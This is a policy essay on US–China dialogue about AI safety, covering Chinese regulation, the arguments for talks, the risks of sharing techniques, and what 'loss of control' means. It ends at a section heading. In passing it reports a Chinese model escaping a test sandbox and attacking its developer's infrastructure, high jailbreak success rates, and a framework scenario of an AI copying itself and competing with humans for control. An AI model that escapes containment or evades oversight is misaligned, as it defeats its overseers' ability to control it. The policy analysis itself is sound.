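Researchers who compare lists of principles usually find a lot of agreement. *From What to How* (2019) compared the Beijing principles with four Western or international documents and found a "remarkable similarity". Fung and Etienne cite two larger surveys, of 84 and 36 documents, that also found general convergence. But these surveys mainly record which topics the documents mention, and two governments can both mention privacy and mean different things by it.

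Fung and Etienne looked for such differences by closely reading just two texts, the 2019 Chinese governance principles and the European Union's ethics guidelines. Some of the differences they found are in tone. For example, transparency is a requirement in the European text, but something developers should "continuously improve" in the Chinese one. On fairness, the EU emphasises groups defined by gender, ethnicity or disability, while China emphasises lagging regions and industries. The difference over privacy is substantial. European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while the Chinese principles restrict companies and malicious actors but leave the state with full access.

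Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words tend to occur within 15 words of "safety" in official EU, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. On their scale, 1 is the strongest possible association and 0 is what chance would produce. The strongest association was with "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, and that technical adjustments cannot align their rules.

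That conclusion seems too strong. The Chinese word Guo and Zhang searched for, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so it was bound to turn up in passages about public order that an English search for "safety" would miss. "Stability" also came only just ahead of "evaluation" (0.23). The American texts include President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts may differ from enforcement.

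Their finding is still a useful warning for anyone drafting a joint statement on "AI safety" in general terms. It matters less for a narrow agreement. For example, the other meanings of *anquan* and the question of who may read citizens' data do not affect whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Privacy and public order would become serious obstacles if the talks moved on to deepfakes, disinformation or surveillance.

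The tone of the 2019 principles is also a poor guide to today's duties. The Chinese text was the gentler of the two, but China made labels on AI-generated content compulsory in September 2025. The EU's transparency duties followed in August 2026, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

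### How China's AI rules work in 2026

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that regulators issue separate measures for each technology as it emerges, which lets them respond faster. These measures rest on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. For a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public, the main steps are roughly these:

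1. **Ethics review.** Trial measures issued in April 2026 set up ethical reviews for AI research and development. Their first article, in a machine translation posted by the blog B2fxxx (2026), lists "harmonious" innovation among the aims.
2. **Registration and filing.** The company registers its algorithm and completes an approval process before launch, as the Longterm Wiki describes. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance firm, counted 796 generative AI services on file by May 2026.
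3. **Labelling.** Once the service is running, the company must label the content that its AI generates.
4. **Extra duties for some products.** Special rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* summarises, had companies alert users after two hours of continuous use. It also required a security assessment when a service passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
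5. **Enforcement.** The CAC punishes violations. In 2026 it sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, among others, over labelling, according to Mills.

The system is still growing. In September the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), a Supreme People's Court opinion makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if a court finds them at fault, but sets a stricter standard for robots and other physical AI. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity standards committee released guidelines in May that turn the ethical ideas of "AI for good" and human-centred development into technical guidance.

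The rules have been weakest on the most capable models. In DigiChina's forum in July, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described China's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that chatbots and agents run on, as modest. That may be changing. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported the same month on a state-led benchmark, although the concerns it addresses include data leaks and hallucinations, which are very different from loss of control. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), officials said in November that they were preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment, but they gave no timetable.

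### What each government can promise abroad

Chinese proponents often cite these rules when they address foreigners. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, presents them as experience that could help other countries balance innovation and risk. Xue says in an interview that China legislates quickly when a problem emerges and that no other country is as proactive, though he concedes that governance everywhere tends to lag behind the technology. Such claims imply that China can carry out what it agrees to in the talks.

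If the two governments agreed that developers must report any case in which a model breaks out of its test environment, the CAC could add this requirement to the conditions for filing a service in China. It already knows who the companies are, and a company that refused would risk losing access to the market.

The US government would have a harder time. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic write, and can rewrite, their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Government testing of models depends largely on the companies' agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million, but it is a state law, so the US government cannot offer it to China as a federal commitment. To create a general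 duty to report, the administration would probably need Congress to legislate or the companies to consent.

Washington can still promise a good deal about its own conduct, such as warning Beijing of an incident it knows about. It can also act abruptly against a company, as it did when it briefly required licenses for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A Chinese promise also has a weakness, because a regulator that can impose a duty by issuing a notice can drop it just as easily. A US statute takes much longer to pass but is harder for the next president to undo.

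The contrast between state-led and company-led governance is also less sharp than it was. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has published its own policy on systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, has withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. Both measures look much like those of Western companies.

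### Information control and hidden incidents

Critics object that China built this system to control information. Fu herself writes that the government based its AI rules on its experience of regulating the internet. A regulator that is good at finding forbidden political content may know little about testing whether a model can evade its operators.

Sheehan (2026), an American, gives the most useful reply in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He accepts that China's early rules were meant to protect existing information controls, and says that many parts of the system run directly counter to American values on free speech and state power. He thinks the United States should not copy it. But he also calls the rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. Regulators have since used the same registration,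 testing and standards for companion chatbots and AI agents. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from these methods, as Chinese policymakers already learn from American ideas.

Sheehan argues persuasively that regulators can reuse a registry built for censorship. They can add a test for biological risk to a process that already includes other tests. The expertise to design that test is harder to transfer, and Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is a newer field in China than in the United States.

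State direction could also make accidents easier to hide. Officials who answer for social stability have a reason to suppress bad news, and China has fewer outsiders who might reveal it. Fung and Etienne found that Chinese media coverage of AI is mostly favourable, in line with national strategy, while Western journalists see themselves as critics of the industry. One precedent came in January 2020, when police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19.

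Defenders of the Chinese system can answer that Western companies also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and that Chinese developers do disclose problems. Global Times, a state newspaper, printed MiniMax's statement that M4 had shown in testing that it could escape a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, and attack the company's infrastructure. But MiniMax had found and responded to this danger itself, and the article praised Chinese firms for their responsibility. An accident that embarrassed a regulator or a local government would be a harder test of openness. Filing requirements might help Beijing learn of such an accident, but they would not oblige it to tell Washington.

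## Why do Western proponents want to talk to China about AI risk?

Western proponents mostly want talks because an AI disaster that begins in China could reach their countries, and they do not think their governments can prevent it alone. Few trust Beijing, and most also want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Some hope for something like nuclear arms control, others for a regular exchange of safety methods, and some former officials mainly want to find out what China is doing.

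### The catastrophe argument

Someone could misuse an AI model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere, as Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. The United States and China build most of the world's most capable models, so strict safeguards in only one country leave much of the danger in place. If an American model refuses to help someone with a pathogen, that person can try a Chinese one, or the other way round. Each government therefore has a stake in how careful the other country's companies are.

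Europeans make the same argument. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, objects to Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". It argues that winning would be little protection if the loser could still cause a disaster that harmed both countries.

The argument that AI risks cross borders applies to some dangers more than others. A contagious disease can spread between countries and hackers can attack from anywhere, but a self-driving car that fails in Wuhan harms people there. Loss of control is harder to classify because its reach depends on whether the system could copy itself or act on computers abroad. The argument therefore supports talks about a few extreme risks much more than talks about AI in general.

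In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Knight and Singer (2026) add that Chinese safeguards have been weaker than American ones. They cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety controls) got harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 94 percent of the time, and from comparable American models 8 percent of the time. The US government is not a neutral judge of Chinese products, and the model is old, but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone. The American rate is also well above zero, so Chinese officials have reason to worry too.

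A country can also protect itself without talks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses. It kept the model from the public and used it to help selected organizations strengthen their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries and no Chinese institution took part. Those organizations are now better protected against a Chinese hacking model, whatever Beijing does. Protecting people from an unknown pathogen takes longer than patching software, so the case for talks is probably stronger for biology than for cyberattacks.

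### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much one country's safeguards can achieve. Suppose that countries A and B each have a 5% chance, over some period, of causing an AI catastrophe that would harm both, and that a catastrophe in one country makes a catastrophe in the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that both countries avoid causing one is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, which leaves a 9.75% chance of at least one catastrophe.

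| | Risk from A | Risk from B | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Only A acts | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Both act | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |

Even if A removed its own risk completely, it would still face a 5% chance of a catastrophe from B.

Acting alone is still worthwhile. A's cut lowers the total risk by 3.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.96 points from B's later cut. So each country has a reason to improve its own safety whatever the other does, but also a reason to care what the other does.

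Most of the disagreement among Western writers is about whether talks would reduce B's risk, which the example does not show. Even a small reduction would make the talks worthwhile, unless they also helped B to build more dangerous models. If talks lowered B's risk only from 5% to 4%, the total would fall from 5.95% to 4.96%.

The two risks are probably not independent. American and Chinese developers use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could appear in both countries' models. The countries also react to each other. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety. In that case American behaviour would raise the risk from Chinese AI, and American reassurance could lower it.

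### Engaging whoever leads

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that he had invited China to the Bletchley summit because a serious AI strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the same party, had urged him to reconsider. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead of with those "seeking to subvert freedom and democracy".

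Truss was asking which governments deserve to be included, while Sunak was asking which ones could cause or prevent a disaster. A government's character should affect how much others believe it and what they tell it, but it doesn't make its companies' models any less capable. Truss could therefore have accepted Sunak's argument without trusting or approving of the Chinese government.

Sunak invited China to the summit because of its AI capability, but he did not include it in every discussion. The Independent reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which was a more private discussion for "like-minded countries".

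Sunak's reasoning also differs from Bessent's claim that the United States can talk to China because it is in the lead. If Bessent is right, a Chinese lead would remove the American reason for talking. On Sunak's view, a Chinese lead would make talks more urgent for Washington, because the most capable models, and perhaps the most dangerous ones, would be Chinese. The United States would also have more to learn and less to offer, so it would do better to start talks while it is ahead.

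The United States may not lose its lead in AI soon. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now one of the sharpest critics of hopes for an early safety agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he puts China eight months behind. Sheehan thinks the American lead is "far from guaranteed", even in safety research. Brundage and Werner think the lead matters less than it seems to. They argue that American export controls have slowed China but only delay its getting very powerful AI, even if American systems remain better. A model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. If China is eight months behind, its models can already do roughly what the best American ones could do eight months ago.

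The same point makes it harder to justify limiting the talks to two countries. As the technology spreads, more countries will be able to build a model that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a third country with a 5% risk joins the worked example after A and B have both cut theirs to 1%. The total risk rises from 1.99% to 6.89%, which is higher than when there were two countries and only A had cut its risk. Supporters of Sunak's argument would then have to invite the third country too.

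Western proponents would have no similar reason to invite Kenya, which could suffer from an engineered disease but does not build frontier models. If countries are invited based on their ability to cause harm, most of those that Chinese scholars want to include would be left out.

### The arms control analogy

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, base their case for talks on the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they discussed how to keep their nuclear weapons secure because each would have been in danger if terrorists had obtained the other's. Both also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which led to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Kissinger and Allison argue that because there were only two "AI superpowers" in 2023, the United States and China had a "narrow window" to set guidelines against the most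 dangerous uses of AI.

Some Western proponents who compare AI with nuclear weapons also explain where the comparison fails. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the work on nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so rivals cannot count AI systems as they could count missiles. AI also advances too fast for negotiations that take decades. These proponents expect proposals for a pause in development or a single global authority to fail because, they argue, no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival would use against it.

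Their proposal is more modest than their title suggests. They want Biden and Xi to meet and tell each other how they judge the risks, what they are doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they keep their companies from exporting danger. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise the two leaders. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would come only in the longer run. Part of this soon happened. That year, a Biden–Xi meeting took up AI for the first time, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. A year later, Allison (2024) still considered nuclear weapons the most recent comparable case.

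The analogy is also weak because AI could cause great harm without one government attacking another. Kissinger and Allison give much of the credit for nuclear restraint to mutual assured destruction, the knowledge that either side would answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. That threat deters governments, but it does little to deter someone with no country to lose who uses a downloaded model to make a pathogen, and it cannot prevent accidents. The two governments share an interest in preventing such events, but the danger is less vivid to leaders than a missile aimed at their capital.

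Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, is more cautious about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) lists five differences. Two of them, that it is hard to check what a rival has built and that private companies dominate AI, are also in Kissinger and Allison's essay. Sullivan adds that the same AI model can serve both science and warfare, whereas the line between a nuclear power station and a bomb is fairly clear. He also notes that AI risk comes from terrorists and misaligned systems (ones that pursue aims their creators did not intend) as well as hostile states, and that experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

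Sullivan wants sustained, senior diplomacy between the governments, and sees Track 2 talks as valuable but no substitute for it. His agenda covers terrorism, accidental military escalation, market crashes caused by AI trading, and misaligned systems, as well as ways to use AI for the climate and public health. He also says the United States should keep competing for the lead.

This route can be slow. By Sullivan's account, the 2024 nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone wants an AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so Beijing had to differ openly from Moscow to agree. Sullivan concludes that the two countries should start immediately, but one could also conclude that they should start with work that needs no agreed text.

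### Sharing methods without bargaining

Knight and Singer take roughly this approach. They want the two countries to discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what they find. One example is a laboratory study that measures whether an AI model helps people to make something dangerous. Researchers with different levels of expertise would carry out a harmless experiment in place of the dangerous one. They would work in a secure facility, some with the model's help and some with only published literature. The two countries could compare the study's design and safety rules, but they would not share the techniques that experts use to get dangerous help out of a model.

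Knight and Singer would treat safeguards similarly. Officials could discuss content filters and limits on what an AI agent may do, because these sit outside the model, but not anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

Sheehan expects even less from negotiation. In what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks help by spreading good methods and letting each side see what the other is doing. A binding agreement would be a bonus. If Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for American chips, Sheehan would give up on the talks.

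MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, apply this framework to the 2024 statement. In their view, each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so the negotiators settled only the timing and context of the announcement. They hope future understandings will be similar.

The worked example partly supports Sheehan, since each country gains from cutting its own risk even if the other does nothing. But a government that considers only its own security will ignore the harm to everyone else, so it will tend to spend less on safety than would be best for both countries together. This underspending is a common reason for binding agreements, and parallel action does not remove it. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

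### Talking in order to learn about China

Some former officials value talks mainly for the information they provide. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue was a form of "self-preservation". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that talks give the United States "visibility" into where Chinese AI is going and into its successes and failures. Without them, she argued, Americans would lose the chance to understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it".

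This argument does not depend on Beijing changing anything. Even if Chinese officials promise nothing at a meeting, the Americans can still learn what worries them and who has influence. But the argument is awkward to make in public. If Chinese officials hear that the Americans are looking for weaknesses, they will be tempted to send people who know little and reveal even less. They can also use the same meetings to learn about American weaknesses.

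Sheehan values information because leaders who know nothing about a rival's tests and safeguards tend to assume that it is racing ahead without any, which makes them less willing to slow down themselves. Better information could calm both sides, but only if each side wants the other to understand what it is doing.

Sheehan also argues that talks can help Americans judge whether China takes a risk seriously. Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take it "very seriously", but specialists who discuss a problem with their counterparts for a day can usually tell whether those counterparts have thought about it. They can ask what the Chinese developers test for, what result would stop a release and what happened the last time a model failed. Vague answers would suggest that China has not done much yet, though good ones would not prove that it will act.

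### What can the United States share safely?

Helping a rival make its AI safer might also make that AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines this problem using the history of permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without the right codes. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

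Many AI safety techniques are much harder to separate from the systems they protect. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make it more useful, or more loyal to Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking skills can become training material for hacking. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese companies that are short of chips.

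RAND also worries that better safety measures could encourage China to move faster on AI. American officials refused to share the nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it felt more in control of them. More reliable AI might similarly encourage the Chinese armed forces to use it where even a rare failure could start a crisis.

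How serious this danger is depends on what China would do without American help. If China would put AI into its armed forces and infrastructure anyway, its case is more like that of the Soviet Union, which already had its weapons, than that of Pakistan. China now seems more likely than not to do so, though perhaps not for every military use.

RAND considers it safer to discuss how AI is managed than how it is engineered. Suitable topics include incident reporting, risk management and the point at which a model's abilities should cause alarm. The United States might even gain more than it gives, because when RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

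Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio, reach a similar conclusion more systematically. They ask whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or allow sabotage, such as through a hidden back door in shared software. They consider shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of models, although they do not rule out either of the riskier options.

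This complicates Knight and Singer's proposal to put model testing near the top of the agenda. They can reply that they would share only the design of a test. But a test for dangerous abilities depends heavily on the testers' skill at bringing those abilities out, and a clumsy attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. So the design may be the safest information to share but also the least useful. Chinese testers can supply some of the missing skill themselves. Knight and Singer report that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models in seven areas of frontier risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

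Sheehan proposes a rule of thumb for the cases in between. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, and a small gain in a dangerous skill could matter more than a large gain in an ordinary one. But officials using the rule would at least weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, whereas a ban on sharing anything useful would be based only on the risks.

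Chinese researchers may also discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND accepts this, but replies that even a few months' delay could be valuable if AI progress speeds up. That is a reasonable argument for withholding new technical methods, but a weak one for refusing to discuss how to write an incident report. It is weaker still if, as McGuire says, China is already obtaining American technology by smuggling chips and copying the abilities of American models, because a carefully prepared meeting would probably leak very little by comparison.

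### Would talks buy time for Beijing?

McGuire believes the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He still accepts a dialogue limited to safety, provided Washington also tightens export controls and widens its lead.

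Sullivan, who served in the same White House, judges the Geneva meeting more favorably. Sullivan writes that it produced no significant results, but that the two sides identified important risks that needed more work. Singer agrees with McGuire about who came to Geneva, but thinks China has changed since then. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab's tests, whose results Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found similar to his own company's.

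Talks could give Beijing more time in two ways. American officials might hold back new restrictions to avoid spoiling a summit, or the United States might keep to an agreement that China broke. The first is possible, but the talks had not stopped new American restrictions by November 2026, when He Lifeng was still complaining about them.

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute fears that an AI agreement would be as easy to break as two earlier arms control treaties, because outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one that was cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

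These are good reasons to be careful about signing a treaty, but not to avoid talks, which the institute itself welcomes. The objection barely applies to Sheehan's proposal, because neither side would slow down in return for the other's promise. It is more serious for the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the two governments to explore pacing the development of the most advanced AI so that humans can keep control of it. A country that slowed down would lose ground if the other only pretended to.

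McGuire expects that China would negotiate seriously if it were much further behind and feared American AI, but nuclear history does not support this very well. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to hand its weapons to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb within three years. China has also refused serious arms control with the United States for decades, although its nuclear arsenal has been far smaller. A country that is behind may prefer to catch up before negotiating.

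### Are the talks only words?

People who think talks produce only words mainly cite the 2024 nuclear statement. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both governments would have kept humans in control anyway, the statement changed neither government's policy. McGuire calls the statement sensible, but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

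Knight and Singer offer a more encouraging precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the Chinese government punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of inheritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules in this area now resemble Western ones, at least on paper. But the scandal embarrassed China at home and abroad, so it is hard to say how much foreign encouragement contributed. China also had less to lose by restricting gene-edited babies than it would by restricting its AI companies.

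Chinese interest in frontier AI safety also seems to be growing. According to a column republished by Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the subject rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Publishing papers is not the same as acting on safety, but writing them trains the people who would have to design the tests.

Some proponents also think talks can be useful before they produce any results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast discussion that draws on seven years of Track 2 talks about AI and national security, also stresses the value of sustained contact. As in other kinds of crisis, an official who receives an alarming message will judge it better if he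 knows the sender and they have already agreed on what the terms mean.

Who attends the talks therefore matters a great deal. The R Street Institute objects that Bessent's Treasury Department is suited to tariffs and currencies and "has no business" setting technical norms for AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials to bring technical experts from the agencies that work on AI, so that someone in the room can judge the answers about testing.

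## Which risks does each side put first?

Neither government has published a ranking of AI risks, so this comparison relies on what particular officials and experts emphasise. Leading Chinese AI scholars name loss of control as the worst danger, but China's binding rules mostly deal with political content, and its diplomats talk most about countries being left out. US Treasury Secretary Bessent worries mainly about non-state actors and China getting ahead, while some American supporters of talks would put loss of control first. The two countries agree most clearly about misuse by terrorists and criminals.

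### Xue Lan's categories and Fu Ying's levels

In the interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue Lan divides AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. He calls loss of control the "most concerning". He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, but systemic risk is only starting to, because society has not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

Xue worries that AI might begin to improve itself in a continuous cycle, without human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. He says this stage "must be avoided". He also mentions growing talk of a pause among AI developers, but gives no direct answer when the interviewer asks whether one could work. Xue was speaking to the *People's Daily*, for Chinese readers, so he had less reason than usual to repeat what foreigners want to hear.

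Fu Ying described three levels of concern in February 2025, without ranking them. The first is the everyday use of AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and city management. The second is future AI risks and international cooperation on them. The third is "geopolitical interference", by which she mainly means American efforts to block China's technological progress. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in Beijing in 2019 that if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

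### Rivalry as a safety risk

Fu suggests that rivalry is itself a danger. On that view, better relations are a safety measure, and talks are worth holding even if they produce no technical agreement. If rivalry is only an obstacle to talks, diplomats can work around it by choosing narrow topics and leaving the big disputes aside. Fu's view also widens the agenda to include disputes such as export controls. McGuire complained that Chinese diplomats used the 2024 Geneva meeting to protest against these controls, but on Fu's view the protest was about a safety issue.

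Fu's argument has some merit, since a developer who fears being overtaken has a reason to cut testing short. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), several people at Chinese AI labs made a similar point at the 2026 World AI Conference, saying that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. Their own labs would also benefit if Washington relaxed its controls. Fu blames the rivalry almost entirely on the United States, which makes her version of the argument hard for an American official to accept.

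Bessent also treats the rivalry as a source of danger, but he fears losing it. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the greatest AI risk was China surpassing the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*. In an interview reported in Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*, he asked viewers to imagine "China or some non-state actor" being ahead. Measures that widen the American lead would reassure Bessent but worsen the problem Fu describes.

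Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television proposed that the two sides begin by separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress thinks any serious discussion would have to start with that distinction. The risk Bessent considers greatest would probably count as competition. Fu's third level is harder to classify, because she argues that the competition is part of the safety problem.

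### What do "controllable" and "loss of control" mean?

Chinese officials have said for years that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*). In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over AI technology, and from the early 2020s they also wrote explicitly about humans keeping control of AI. Sheehan believes that the standard phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" first appeared in the 2021 ethical norms, which came from a committee that Xue chaired.

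"Loss of control" (*shikong*) is a newer term among China's top leaders. Xi used it in January 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, while discussing future technologies in general. In July he told the Shanghai conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk in relation to AI specifically.

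The newer phrase is not much more precise. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) says that the Chinese literature has no established definition of the phrase as applied to AI. Its author, the military law scholar Li Qiang (not China's premier), proposes that it mean either that a system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or that humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first part is broad enough that it could cover a chatbot that gets an answer wrong.

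Li also counts it as loss of control if terrorists learn from an AI model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Most Western writers would call that misuse. The Chinese usage makes sense if "loss of control" refers to dangerous knowledge rather than the machine. But two delegations could agree that loss of control is the most urgent risk while one means a rogue AI system and the other means terrorists using AI to make weapons.

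### Do Chinese leaders share the alignment researchers' worry?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and many fear that a very capable system with different aims could escape human control. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders have this risk in mind. She points to an essay, published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech, that seems to define human control as preserving human judgement and power. By that definition, people could lose control by leaving too many decisions to machines, even if every machine did as it was told.

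Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support her view. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Sheehan cautions that although Xi has called for "early warning and emergency response systems", China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about harmful content.

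China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also left the sentence about loss of control out of its summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). This is weak evidence of indifference, because the ministry kept Xi's call for AI to remain "always under human control" and also cut his sentence about the diversity of civilizations, a favourite official theme.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies alignment, takes the opposite view from Arcesati. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents Xi's sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI wants an international agreement on AI, so it has a reason to read Chinese statements hopefully.

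Better evidence comes from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared in September 2025, a year before the current version. It describes a scenario familiar to alignment researchers, in which an AI system becomes far more intelligent than its makers expected, acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. As countermeasures, the framework suggests regular tests by developers, "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

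The framework is not binding. But Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that its main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which makes it less likely that the drafters included the scenario to impress foreigners. Chinese scientists had written about such dangers earlier. In 2021, for example, Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI lab, co-wrote a paper on the risks of human-level AI and how to control it (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

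In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu suggests two reasons why the Chinese leadership's tone has changed. Officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but Chinese models are now close to the frontier. China also wants other countries to accept it as a leader on AI. Lu does not claim to know which reason matters more.

Arcesati's doubt therefore seems reasonable about Xi and his colleagues, but much less so about Chinese scientists and the people who draft standards, some of whom clearly mean roughly what alignment researchers mean. Xi has adopted these experts' phrase and has also spoken of "inherent" risks, which Arcesati reads as a possible reference to flaws in the models. But we can't tell from either choice of words how much he worries about a model evading its operators. It would be stronger evidence of concern if regulators began requiring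 companies to test for this before releasing a model.

### Loss of control or non-state actors?

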